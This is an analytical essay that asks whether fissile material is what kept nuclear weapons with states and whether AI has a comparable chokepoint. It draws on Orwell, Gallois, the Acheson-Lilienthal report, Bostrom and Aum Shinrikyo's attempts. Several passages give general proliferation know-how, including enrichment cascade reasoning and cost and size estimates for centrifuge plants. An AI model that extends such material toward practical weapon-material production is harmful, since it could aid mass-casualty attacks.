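# Fissile material as the barrier that kept nuclear weapons with states, and whether AI has one like it

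## The argument and the terms it uses

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no group smaller than a state has ever had one. The usual explanation is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making either takes an industry that only governments have built. If a scarce material kept nuclear weapons in the hands of states, it matters whether the power that comes with artificial intelligence (AI) depends on anything equally scarce. People have asked who can afford the decisive weapon, and what follows for everyone else, since the bomb was first built.

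In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in the London weekly Tribune on 19 October 1945, George Orwell complained that newspapers had printed many diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He proposed a rule, with exceptions, that ages whose dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and muskets and hand grenades as democratic ones. His main evidence was the musket, which was fairly efficient and could be produced by almost any country. Orwell credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.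 He thought every later development had favoured the state over the individual. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

Orwell recalled that while the bomb was still a rumour, many people believed that splitting the atom was purely a problem for physicists, and that once they had solved it, a lone madman in a laboratory could blow up civilisation. If they had been right, the distinction between great and small states would have disappeared and the state's power over the individual would have shrunk. President Truman's remarks persuaded Orwell that the bomb was extremely expensive and took an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. He therefore expected that two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, would rule the world between them, and that subject peoples would lose any hope of revolt. He thought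 a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state.

Fifteen years later Pierre Gallois, a retired French air force general who had put his ideas to Charles de Gaulle in person, described the same weapon as a leveller. Gallois (1960), in *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire* ("In Defence of Nuclear Armament"), argued that in matters of security there need no longer be strong and weak nations. His example was Denmark, which had never been able to make Germany respect its sovereignty and could do nothing alone against the Soviet Union. If Denmark had one submarine armed with nuclear missiles, he wrote, an invader would have to risk half a dozen large cities for the Jutland coast. In the same way, he argued, Britain could balance 1,300 Soviet strategic bombers and 250 divisions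 with 150 bombers and 60 missiles, because superior numbers would not save twenty or thirty Russian cities from retaliation.

In *La disuasión con medios nucleares*, the Spanish military writer Galdon Domenech explains the mechanics behind what Gallois's readers came to know as the equalizing power of the atom. A force's destructive power is the destruction each shot can do multiplied by the number of delivery vehicles. With conventional explosives, each shot did little damage, so the number of vehicles decided wars, and that number depended on population and heavy industry. Nuclear explosives made each shot so destructive that a handful of missiles could do what had once taken fleets of bombers.

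Gallois knew that a Danish reply would be a kind of suicide and that a Danish government might prefer servitude, but he argued that no aggressor could count on that choice. Let *V* be what the attacker hopes to gain, *D* the damage the victim could do in return, and *p* the attacker's estimate of the probability that the victim would retaliate. An attack is a bad bet whenever *p* × *D* is greater than *V*. If Moscow put the chance of a Danish reply at only one in ten, its expected loss would still be more than half a city. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the English version of Gallois's book *The Balance of Terror*, reported a similar formula, in which the power to dissuade is the product of a country's weapons and its intention to use them, and objected that it commits governments to a permanent game of poker. Gallois accepted that a small national force is believable only in extreme danger, when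 a country must choose between near-total destruction and the harshest servitude. Such a force offers protection against conquest, but not equality in world affairs.

Orwell feared the bomb as an instrument of oligarchy and Gallois thought it close to providential, yet their accounts are compatible. Orwell wrote that the bomb would put its possessors "on a basis of military equality", which is also Gallois's thesis. Gallois answered the worry about proliferation by arguing that even a few nuclear weapons require an economic, industrial and intellectual base. He supposed that a country with such a base would also have leaders able to grasp what the weapons meant. In his view, this requirement would therefore limit how many countries had the bomb and favor those whose leaders understood it.

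Orwell and Gallois disagreed about how many countries could build the bomb. Orwell put the number at three or four. Gallois, as Galdon Domenech relates his view, thought a developed economy and a few thousand physicists and technicians were enough, and that the great powers had found it useful to spread the idea that middling states could not afford the bomb. The present count of nine is closer to Orwell's number than to a world where countries like Denmark have nuclear weapons, though many more states could have afforded the bomb than chose to build it. Both men set the requirements far beyond the reach of a private group. Together, the two essays describe the weapon as levelling power only among the states that hold it.

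### What equalization means

Equalization is the narrowing of a power gap that happens when the weaker side becomes able to deter or seriously hurt the stronger one. It describes a relation between particular parties, and the test for it is to compare what the stronger side could impose on the weaker one before and after. The Denmark in Gallois's example would still have had a small army and economy, but Moscow could have forced less on it.

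The ability to destroy does not guarantee this by itself. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter from the late 1950s, disputed the belief that having bombs is enough to deter enemies. If a surprise attack could destroy the bombs on the ground, even a large number of them would deter nobody. Deterrence requires weapons that can survive the first attack and strike back, which is why Gallois put his Danish missiles in a submarine. Destructive power held by the stronger side widens the gap, and whether a small group gains any power from being able to kill many people is a separate question.

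Equalization also does not require parity, meaning arsenals of roughly equal size. French policy rests on this principle. *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* (Fried, 2026) describes a force that does not seek parity or numerical superiority, only the capacity to inflict damage that an aggressor would find unacceptable. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992. Fried reads this as a possible loosening of the principle, but it leaves France with far fewer warheads than Russia. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that dictators, too, need only a few bombs, and that a few are easy to hide. Parity can also exist without equalization. The United States and the Soviet Union reached rough parity in the 1970s, but countries without the bomb remained as far behind them as before.

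A technology can spread widely without narrowing the gap between the strong and the weak. In Orwell's lifetime, people had said that the aeroplane abolished frontiers and had expected radio to bring nations together, but he judged that both had strengthened the state. If everyone acquires a tool but the strongest acquire a better version, the weak can end up further behind than they started. An AI model on a hundred million phones has spread widely, but it has equalized power only if some of the phones' owners can now deter or hurt an opponent they previously could not.

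### Nuclear material and AI models

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists call a nucleus "fissile" if slow neutrons can split it. In arms control, fissile material usually means material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), from the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, names the lack of such material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The constraint depends on who holds the material, since the world had about 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 of separated plutonium in 2024.

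Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Typical power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons programmes typically go to 90 percent or more. Separating the two isotopes is slow and expensive because they have almost the same chemical and physical properties and differ in mass by little more than one percent. By contrast, it is easy to turn HEU into ordinary reactor fuel by diluting it with natural uranium.

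Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in reactors when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until someone extracts it, a process called reprocessing. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so they can be separated chemically, and for this reason the Union of Concerned Scientists rates the separation as easier than enrichment. But used fuel is so radioactive that the work must be done behind heavy shielding with remote-controlled equipment, and a country that wants to reprocess must first have used fuel from a reactor.

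The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. Such a model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them, and training sets the numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Further training rewards the model for useful answers or for solving problems. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes so much arithmetic that it occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

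Running a model uses its numbers without changing them. A user's text goes in, the chips combine it with the model's numbers to produce one more fragment of text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each number in the model and each fragment of training text, and running takes about two for each number and each fragment processed. A model of 400 billion numbers trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 8 × 10¹⁴ to write an answer a thousand fragments long. Training it would therefore take as much computation as writing 45 billion such answers. An AI agent working for hours may write millions of fragments, but training would still take more than a million times as much computation.

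Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, which are stored as a computer file. At two bytes per number, the weights of the model just described would fill 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file, suitable chips and ordinary software can run the model without repeating the training or asking the developer. Some companies therefore keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. Unlike a state that gives away HEU, a developer that gives away weights still has all of them.

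### The argument in six steps

Jay Stanley (2025) applies Orwell's question to AI in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, language models looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build them. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope they would be more like a musket, because more developers could build models and because developers had compressed them enough for people to do useful work on their own machines. He separates the question of whether building a model remains big science on the scale of the Manhattan Project from the question of whether people can run a good one on local hardware. These correspond to the difference between training a model and running it.

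Stanley's concern is the freedom of ordinary people, and his fear is that a few companies will control what everyone uses. The same observation about cheap, portable models supports a broader and less comfortable argument, which takes the history of the bomb as its model:

1. The bomb equalizes whoever holds it, since even a weak holder can deter or seriously hurt a much stronger opponent.
2. Nobody can make a bomb without fissile material.
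3. Only states can produce fissile material.
4. Others cannot get it from states, whether by gift, purchase or theft.
5. The power that AI confers needs no input of this kind.
6. So AI will equalize down to small groups and individuals.

Premises (2) to (4) explain why non-state actors, meaning groups or persons without a government's authority or resources, have never had the bomb. They treat fissile material as a chokepoint, an input that every route to a capability needs and few can make, so that whoever controls the input controls the capability. Premise (1) describes what the bomb does for those who get it. Premise (5) is that AI has no such chokepoint, and (6) describes something close to Orwell's bicycle bomb. This relies on the unstated assumption that AI does for its holder what (1) attributes to nuclear weapons. Premise (5) and the step from it to (6) are the most disputed parts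 of the argument.

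## What a chokepoint is, and why bomb design was not one

Six tests determine whether an input is a chokepoint. If it fails even one, people may be able to get around whoever controls it.

1. Every route to the capability needs the input. Every omelette needs eggs, so a shop with the only eggs in town decides who eats omelettes.
2. Nothing can replace it. When butter becomes expensive, bakers switch to margarine, and whoever controls the butter loses his hold over them.
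3. Making it is costly. Every cook needs salt, but salt is so cheap to produce that anyone who tried to withhold it would only attract competitors.
4. Nobody can copy it. A baker who gives away a cake has one cake fewer, while a baker who gives away the recipe still has it and can give it away again.
5. Others can detect its production. A town council can easily find out who is running a sawmill, but not who is brewing beer in a cellar.
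6. Few people hold it. A good lock protects a flat until the landlord has handed keys to forty tenants and got none of them back.

Most inputs meet these tests to some degree, and the degree can change. Whether a capability needs an input depends on the laws of nature, but the cost of making the input depends on engineering, and the number of holders depends on how carefully the owners guard it. An input can stop being a chokepoint because someone finds a cheaper process or an owner grows careless.

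A taboo or a law can also keep a capability rare without a chokepoint. A taboo restrains people who could act but would not consider it, and it works only on those who share it. In *National Insecurity*, an article on nuclear terrorism, Robert Chesney (1997) cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which broke the taboo on weapons of mass destruction with nerve gas attacks in 1994 and 1995. The second attack, on the Tokyo subway, killed 12 people and injured more than 5,000. A law threatens punishment, so it fails against people who expect to escape or who do not care. Laws and chokepoints work well together, because a government can police a scarce and conspicuous material far more easily than an idea.

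A temporary lead can be mistaken for a chokepoint, since in both cases only a few have the capability. But a lead shrinks as rivals learn, whereas a chokepoint still stops people who know exactly what they need. The United States had a lead in 1945, when it alone had the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by government advisers in March 1946, assumed that this monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and sought a more durable basis for control.

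### Fissile material

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) identified uranium as the chokepoint. A board of five wrote it: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos; David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority; and three industrial executives. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, had appointed the board.

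The board began with the popular idea that nations should outlaw atomic bombs and let inspectors check that they had complied. After seven weeks, it unanimously rejected the idea. Much of the work in peaceful and military programmes uses the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with material it was producing lawfully. The board cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists worked.

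The members were more hopeful because the problem had limits. Uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, and they did not expect later discoveries to change that. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, protection would be "vastly more difficult". Another metal, thorium, could contribute only where someone already had a fair amount of uranium. Rich deposits of either metal seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area anyone would have to watch.

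The board therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous operation, leaving the safe ones to nations and companies. This would also make cheating easier to detect. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would itself be a "red light", whereas if governments could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to prove that a mine's purpose was not peaceful.

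Barnard and colleagues wanted checks at every stage from ore to weapon because they did not believe that control at any single point would be enough. They proposed taking weapons research, among other activities, out of national hands. They also admitted that a country might conceal even a vast effort. The Soviet Union blocked a version of their proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, and the mines and plants stayed under national control.

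Half a century later, Chesney identified the same material by elimination. He asked which step toward a nuclear weapon a government could make hardest for terrorists at a reasonable cost. They would need technical knowledge, money, equipment, transport, willpower, credibility and fissile material. The knowledge was already public. He cited a congressional agency's estimate that a weapon would cost less than $1 million, a figure that makes sense only for a group that already has the material. No government could count on dissuading every fanatic. Fissile material was the only item left that a government could realistically deny them, and Chesney called it the nuclear chokepoint.

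Experts disagree about how easy the other steps are. In *Nuclear Terrorism Threats and Responses*, a paper for the US National Academies, Hansell found that American weapons specialists agreed some terrorist groups could build a primitive device if they obtained the material. A Russian government white paper of 2006 rated the probability of this as low because the task was so complex. If the Russian view is right, terrorists would first have to obtain the material and would then face a second obstacle in building the device. Experts at the US Department of Homeland Security did not believe that terrorists could produce the material themselves.

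Fissile material also meets the test about copying, since a state that gives some away has less. It does less well on the tests about detection and the number of holders. Chesney thought the production technologies extraordinarily difficult to hide, yet he noted that Iraq's enrichment programme had progressed far beyond what outside observers expected before the 1991 Gulf War. By the time he wrote, the Soviet collapse had also left large stocks poorly guarded, and anyone who could buy or steal from them would avoid the difficulty of production.

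### Design knowledge

A bomb needs a design as well as material, so design knowledge meets the first test, but it does badly on the others. Capable physicists who cannot get a design can work out their own, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a production plant. The result can be copied like any document, and inspectors cannot detect people reading and calculating.

In 1945 many Americans believed that the bomb rested on what Barnard and colleagues called "a few simple, static secrets". Barnard's board thought this was wrong. Acheson's committee estimated that a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years might save as much as a year if it were given the information needed for the first international negotiations. The committee thought the disclosure would make no appreciable difference to a country working more slowly.

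The US government later tested the value of secrecy directly. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", any of the unknown number that might follow. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that has published the declassified records, the managers let the team communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal anything through facial expressions.

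The laboratory had planned for the Nth Country Experiment to take one year, but it took about three, ending with a hypothetical test in April 1967. Its conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies before they learned whether their design would have worked. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson recalled that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

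The result applies to people like the participants. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and had the laboratory's computers. Nobody built the device. Two Livermore scientists wrote a critique that remains heavily redacted, and the Nuclear Museum reports that some experts question the designers' confidence. Frank also thought that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints, because part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice.

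The real barrier was producing the plutonium. The team's design took about three person-years. The report named plutonium production as the major expense of the weapon itself, with a typical estimate of $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country could pay for this. If the plants employed 300 people, running them for one year would take about a hundred times as much labour as the design.

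In 1979 the US government went to court to keep bomb design information secret. The Progressive, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the activist Howard Morland, who had used public sources and claimed to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen using a public library. In March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) forbade publication. According to the reference article *U.S. v. The Progressive*, this was the first prior restraint (an order that stops a text before it appears) of its kind in American history.

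The injunction lasted about half a year. In September, newspapers printed a letter containing similar information, and the government abandoned the case. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and the magazine published the article. The case shows that a government with a strong statute and a willing judge could not hold back an idea that several outsiders had reached on their own, though it does not show that Morland's readers could have built anything. No private group has had a nuclear weapon in the decades since, so secrecy about design cannot be what stopped them.

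Secrecy still has some value. Even the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, finds it hard to fault the view that design information deserves special protection. Withholding details slows a newcomer down and leads to mistakes. Acheson's committee was referring to this kind of delay when it estimated that disclosure could save a newcomer up to a year.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

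Orwell briefly imagined a bomb as cheap as a bicycle. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might have happened if the material had been as easy to get as the design. In his scenario, which is physically impossible, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

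In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade colleagues to stop their research without hinting at the reason. Even if the US government closed every physics department, the banned researchers would guess the secret and foreign researchers would discover it. Governments could then try to remove the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. In the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people abandon the remaining ones, and the authorities execute anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

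The expected number of attackers is *N* × *m* × *a*, where *N* is the population, *m* the share of people who would destroy a city if they could, and *a* the share of those people who are able to. Bostrom does not assume that many people are murderous, but he thinks it plausible that *m* is more than one in a million. In a population of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and if only one in a hundred of them had the ability, 80 people could destroy a city. In the real world, *a* has been zero for anyone who must make fissile material without a state, so the number of people who want to destroy a city has not mattered.

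Bostrom uses the story to introduce a general hypothesis that at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

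He then considers how the world could protect itself. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic. Restricting access to materials is an excellent response to some threats, he writes, but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. Changing people's motives would also help less than one might expect. Halving *m* would halve the number of attackers, but nobody knows how many it would take to ruin civilization. If that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of four powers of ten, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5 percent of the range. Bostrom himself estimates that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 percent.

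That leaves policing and world order. Preventive policing would have to catch nearly everyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which every person wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. The world would also need a global authority able to compel states to police their citizens, because a single state that refused could endanger everyone. Bostrom sees a reason to develop the capacity in advance, since such a system might take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

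Bostrom claims that the possibility of an easy weapon counts in favour of more policing and global governance, in proportion to how probable it is. He does not conclude that the world should adopt these measures, and he warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacked his proposal as a one-size-fits-all remedy. When a reader objected, the author conceded that Bostrom offers only one consideration among others, but still thought that even this narrower claim was wrong.

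The economist Robin Hanson, replying to an early version of Bostrom's argument in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), objected that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups become able to do more damage over time. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had looked for a strong trend and found none. This counts more against people who say that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable than against Bostrom, whose argument needs only one unlucky discovery, which might follow decades of calm. Hanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that stronger government causes the catastrophe in some extreme scenarios, and Bostrom says almost nothing about how to weigh these against his own. Hanson compared this to the legal saying that bad cases make bad law.

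Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* questions whether the number of people who want destruction stays fixed while governments tighten control. The effect is named after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. If total surveillance produces more people like her, *m* rises as *a* falls, which partly defeats the purpose of the surveillance. A fictional character is weak evidence for this, though Ćirković also draws on historical writing about totalitarian regimes. He would rather chart in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous inventions and reduce the appeal of totalitarian movements, and he presents both as additions to Bostrom's proposals.

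These disputes concern what governments should do about future inventions, but the thought experiment also helps explain the history of the bomb. Bostrom's imagined world has the same governments, scientists and laws as the real one and differs only in what a nuclear explosion requires. If that difference alone is enough to let anyone build a bomb, policy did not create the barrier. Real events support this. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The plan for international ownership of uranium and the attempt to suppress Morland's article both failed, yet small groups still could not make the fissile material.

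Policy did influence what happened behind that barrier. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for there being only nine nuclear states, and whether stocks are safe from thieves depends on the people guarding them. The comparison also doesn't settle how high the barrier must be. Bostrom describes an intermediate case in which five semi-skilled people could produce one small bomb in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive in that world, although the danger from a well-funded terrorist group would increase substantially. That conclusion would not carry over to a weapon that took the same effort but could kill billions.

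The real world could also move closer to that intermediate case. A nuclear bomb will always need fissile material, but that material could become cheaper to make. Bostrom would discourage research that might make enrichment cheaper or easier to hide, because a small saving on nuclear power would not be worth the risk. Barnard and colleagues had seen the problem in 1946. They thought enrichment plants would probably always be enormous and use huge amounts of power, like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but added that this "is not a law of nature."

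## Why producing fissile material has taken a state

The plants at Oak Ridge were enormous because a single separation step enriches uranium only slightly. Separation relies on the small difference in mass between uranium-235 and uranium-238. Engineers therefore link many stages into a chain called a cascade, in which each stage passes uranium slightly richer in uranium-235 on to the next and sends the rest back.

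The gains from each stage of enrichment compound like interest. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 90 percent enrichment there are nine atoms of uranium-235 for every atom of uranium-238, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 has to grow about 1,250-fold. That would take more than 700 stages if each improved the ratio by 1 percent, or about 75 if each improved it by 10 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a poor process needs a huge plant and how a better one could shrink it. Nearly all the uranium that goes in comes out as waste, so a plant has to process tonnes of it to obtain kilograms of weapon material.

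Producing plutonium doesn't require separating isotopes, but it does require a reactor and a heavily shielded reprocessing plant. According to a declassified American study published by the National Security Archive, reactors had a proven record as a source of weapon material, but they needed more labour, more specialized equipment and more uranium than centrifuges, and were difficult to hide.

### Money and people

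The United States pursued both routes at once during the war. According to the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the American bomb programme had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63 percent of that, and Hanford, which produced plutonium, for 21 percent. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

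The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks these figures correct the popular picture of the bomb as a feat of science. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), nearly three quarters of the money goes to plant, which probably means construction and other one-off costs, and only a quarter to operations. The government was mostly paying for a production system rather than for three bombs. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's failure similarly. German physicists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to applying it on an industrial scale.

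About 130,000 people worked on the project, roughly one American in a thousand. Like the budget, the population of the project's towns was concentrated at the sites that produced fissile material. In 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, about 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge and 15,000 at Richland, beside Hanford, while Los Alamos had 6,000.

These sums overstate what a bomb requires. The project was in a hurry, so it built several enrichment plants at once, plus heavy water plants that it kept in reserve and hardly used. It was also preparing to make many more bombs. Brookings divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four devices that existed then and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but a fifth device would have cost far less because the plants were already built.

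Later estimates are much lower. The Livermore experimenters estimated that plutonium facilities would cost $60 million, or roughly $280 million in 1996 dollars. But *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) reports that Iraq spent $1 billion over about ten years before the 1991 Gulf War without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

The two private groups that most wanted nuclear weapons had less money than a wartime superpower, but one of them, Aum Shinrikyo, was still rich. Al-Qaeda ran on about $30 million a year before the attacks of September 2001, according to a CIA estimate in the 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*. Donors supplied almost all of it, and the group seems to have spent it as quickly as it came in. Aum Shinrikyo took over its members' savings, sold cheap computers and practised fraud and extortion. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist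 Organisation* puts its assets at $300 million to $1 billion.

| Item | Amount | Price year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1945 | $21.6 billion | 1996 | Brookings |
| Oak Ridge alone | $13.6 billion | 1996 | Brookings |
| Hanford alone | $4.5 billion | 1996 | Brookings |
| Los Alamos alone | $0.85 billion | 1996 | Brookings |
| Iraq's programme, ten years | $1 billion | Not stated, probably 1980s | Hymans |
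| Aum Shinrikyo, total assets | $0.3 to $1 billion | Not stated, probably mid-1990s | History of War |
| Al-Qaeda, one year's spending | $0.03 billion | Not stated, probably about 2001 | 9/11 Commission |

Al-Qaeda would have needed about 700 years of income to pay for the Manhattan Project, and 28 years to pay for Los Alamos alone. On the highest estimate of its wealth, Aum could have afforded Los Alamos but only about 7 percent of Oak Ridge. If the wartime methods were the only ones, money would be enough to explain why no group has made fissile material. But money looks like a weaker barrier when the comparison is with Iraq, because on that same estimate Aum owned about as much as Iraq spent on its entire nuclear programme, although a cult cannot turn all its property into laboratories.

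### Aum Shinrikyo's attempt

According to RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), no other terrorist organizations had been as committed as Aum and al-Qaeda to acquiring nuclear material and weapons. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would set off Armageddon and that only his followers would survive it. He attracted more than 300 scientists, many with stalled careers, by promising them money and laboratories for their own research. Their degrees were in fields such as medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering. None was clearly a nuclear physicist, and RAND considers many of them second-rate.

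The cult first tried to buy a weapon. Asahara led a delegation to Russia in 1992 and met senior politicians, and Aum later recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. One leader's notebook contained the entry "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a figure of $15 million, though it is unclear whether he ever discussed this with a seller. Russian officials accepted the cult's friendship, and in one case reportedly a large sum of money, but did not give it nuclear weapons or material. RAND suggests they may have suspected Aum of working for a foreign intelligence service, or feared the consequences of arming a foreign religious sect.

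Aum also tried to mine its own uranium. In 1993 it bought a sheep farm at Banjawarn in Australia, acquired mineral exploration licences through front companies and brought in 25 people with mining equipment. They found little uranium. Members talked to a geologist about shipping ore to Japan, but mining proved extremely difficult, Australia refused to let key people back in, and the group abandoned the effort. Even with ore, Aum would have needed an enrichment plant or a reactor to produce fissile material, and RAND's account contains no sign that it ever had either.

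Asahara's prophecy helped turn the cult towards chemical weapons. He had announced that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and his credibility depended on something dramatic happening by then. The cult's leaders had also begun to grasp how hard it would be to build a nuclear weapon, and their chemical programme was much further along. In 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring on the final war, and the Japanese and Russian authorities then broke up much of the organization.

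Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's engineering, attribute its failures to unchecked fantasy, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. None of these is a shortage of money. But Aum gave up before reaching the expensive and difficult part of the work, so its failure cannot show what would have happened if a rich group had persisted. It is better evidence of what such a group will choose, because the cult had a deadline and took the weapon it could make soonest, which needed no fissile material. The fissile material barrier prevents nuclear explosions, but it does not prevent mass murder by other means.

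The US National Academies' *The Risks Associated with Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2024) describes building and operating plants to produce fissile material as "outside the reach of non-state actors", because the work requires large industrial facilities and scientific expertise. The Academies are less sure that a group that already had highly enriched uranium would fail to make a crude device. The chapter that makes the claim about production treats it as a starting point and does not test it against the cost of particular methods. Some nuclear security researchers have questioned the assumption, arguing that the spread of technology and information has eroded certain barriers, and have examined where governments might need countermeasures.

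### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect towards the outside. Time's *Atoms at Retail*, written when American politicians were first worrying about the machine, compared it to a cream separator. It also quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice president, as saying that advances in the technology had put weapons-grade material within reach of "not just a few but of many nations".

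R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the US State Department, argues that such fears proved right about the technology. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he compares two ways of enriching uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought that in 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million.

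Kemp's figure for the plant is less than al-Qaeda's annual income, and between a fiftieth and a fifteenth of Aum's assets. Adjusting for inflation would make the plant look even cheaper. If the figure is even roughly right, cost no longer explains why private groups have not made fissile material.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) relies mainly on history, including centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could cover. The news site Nextgov, in *Expert* (2014), reported his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. The technology's requirements have stayed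 the same, but ordinary countries now have better skills and machine tools.

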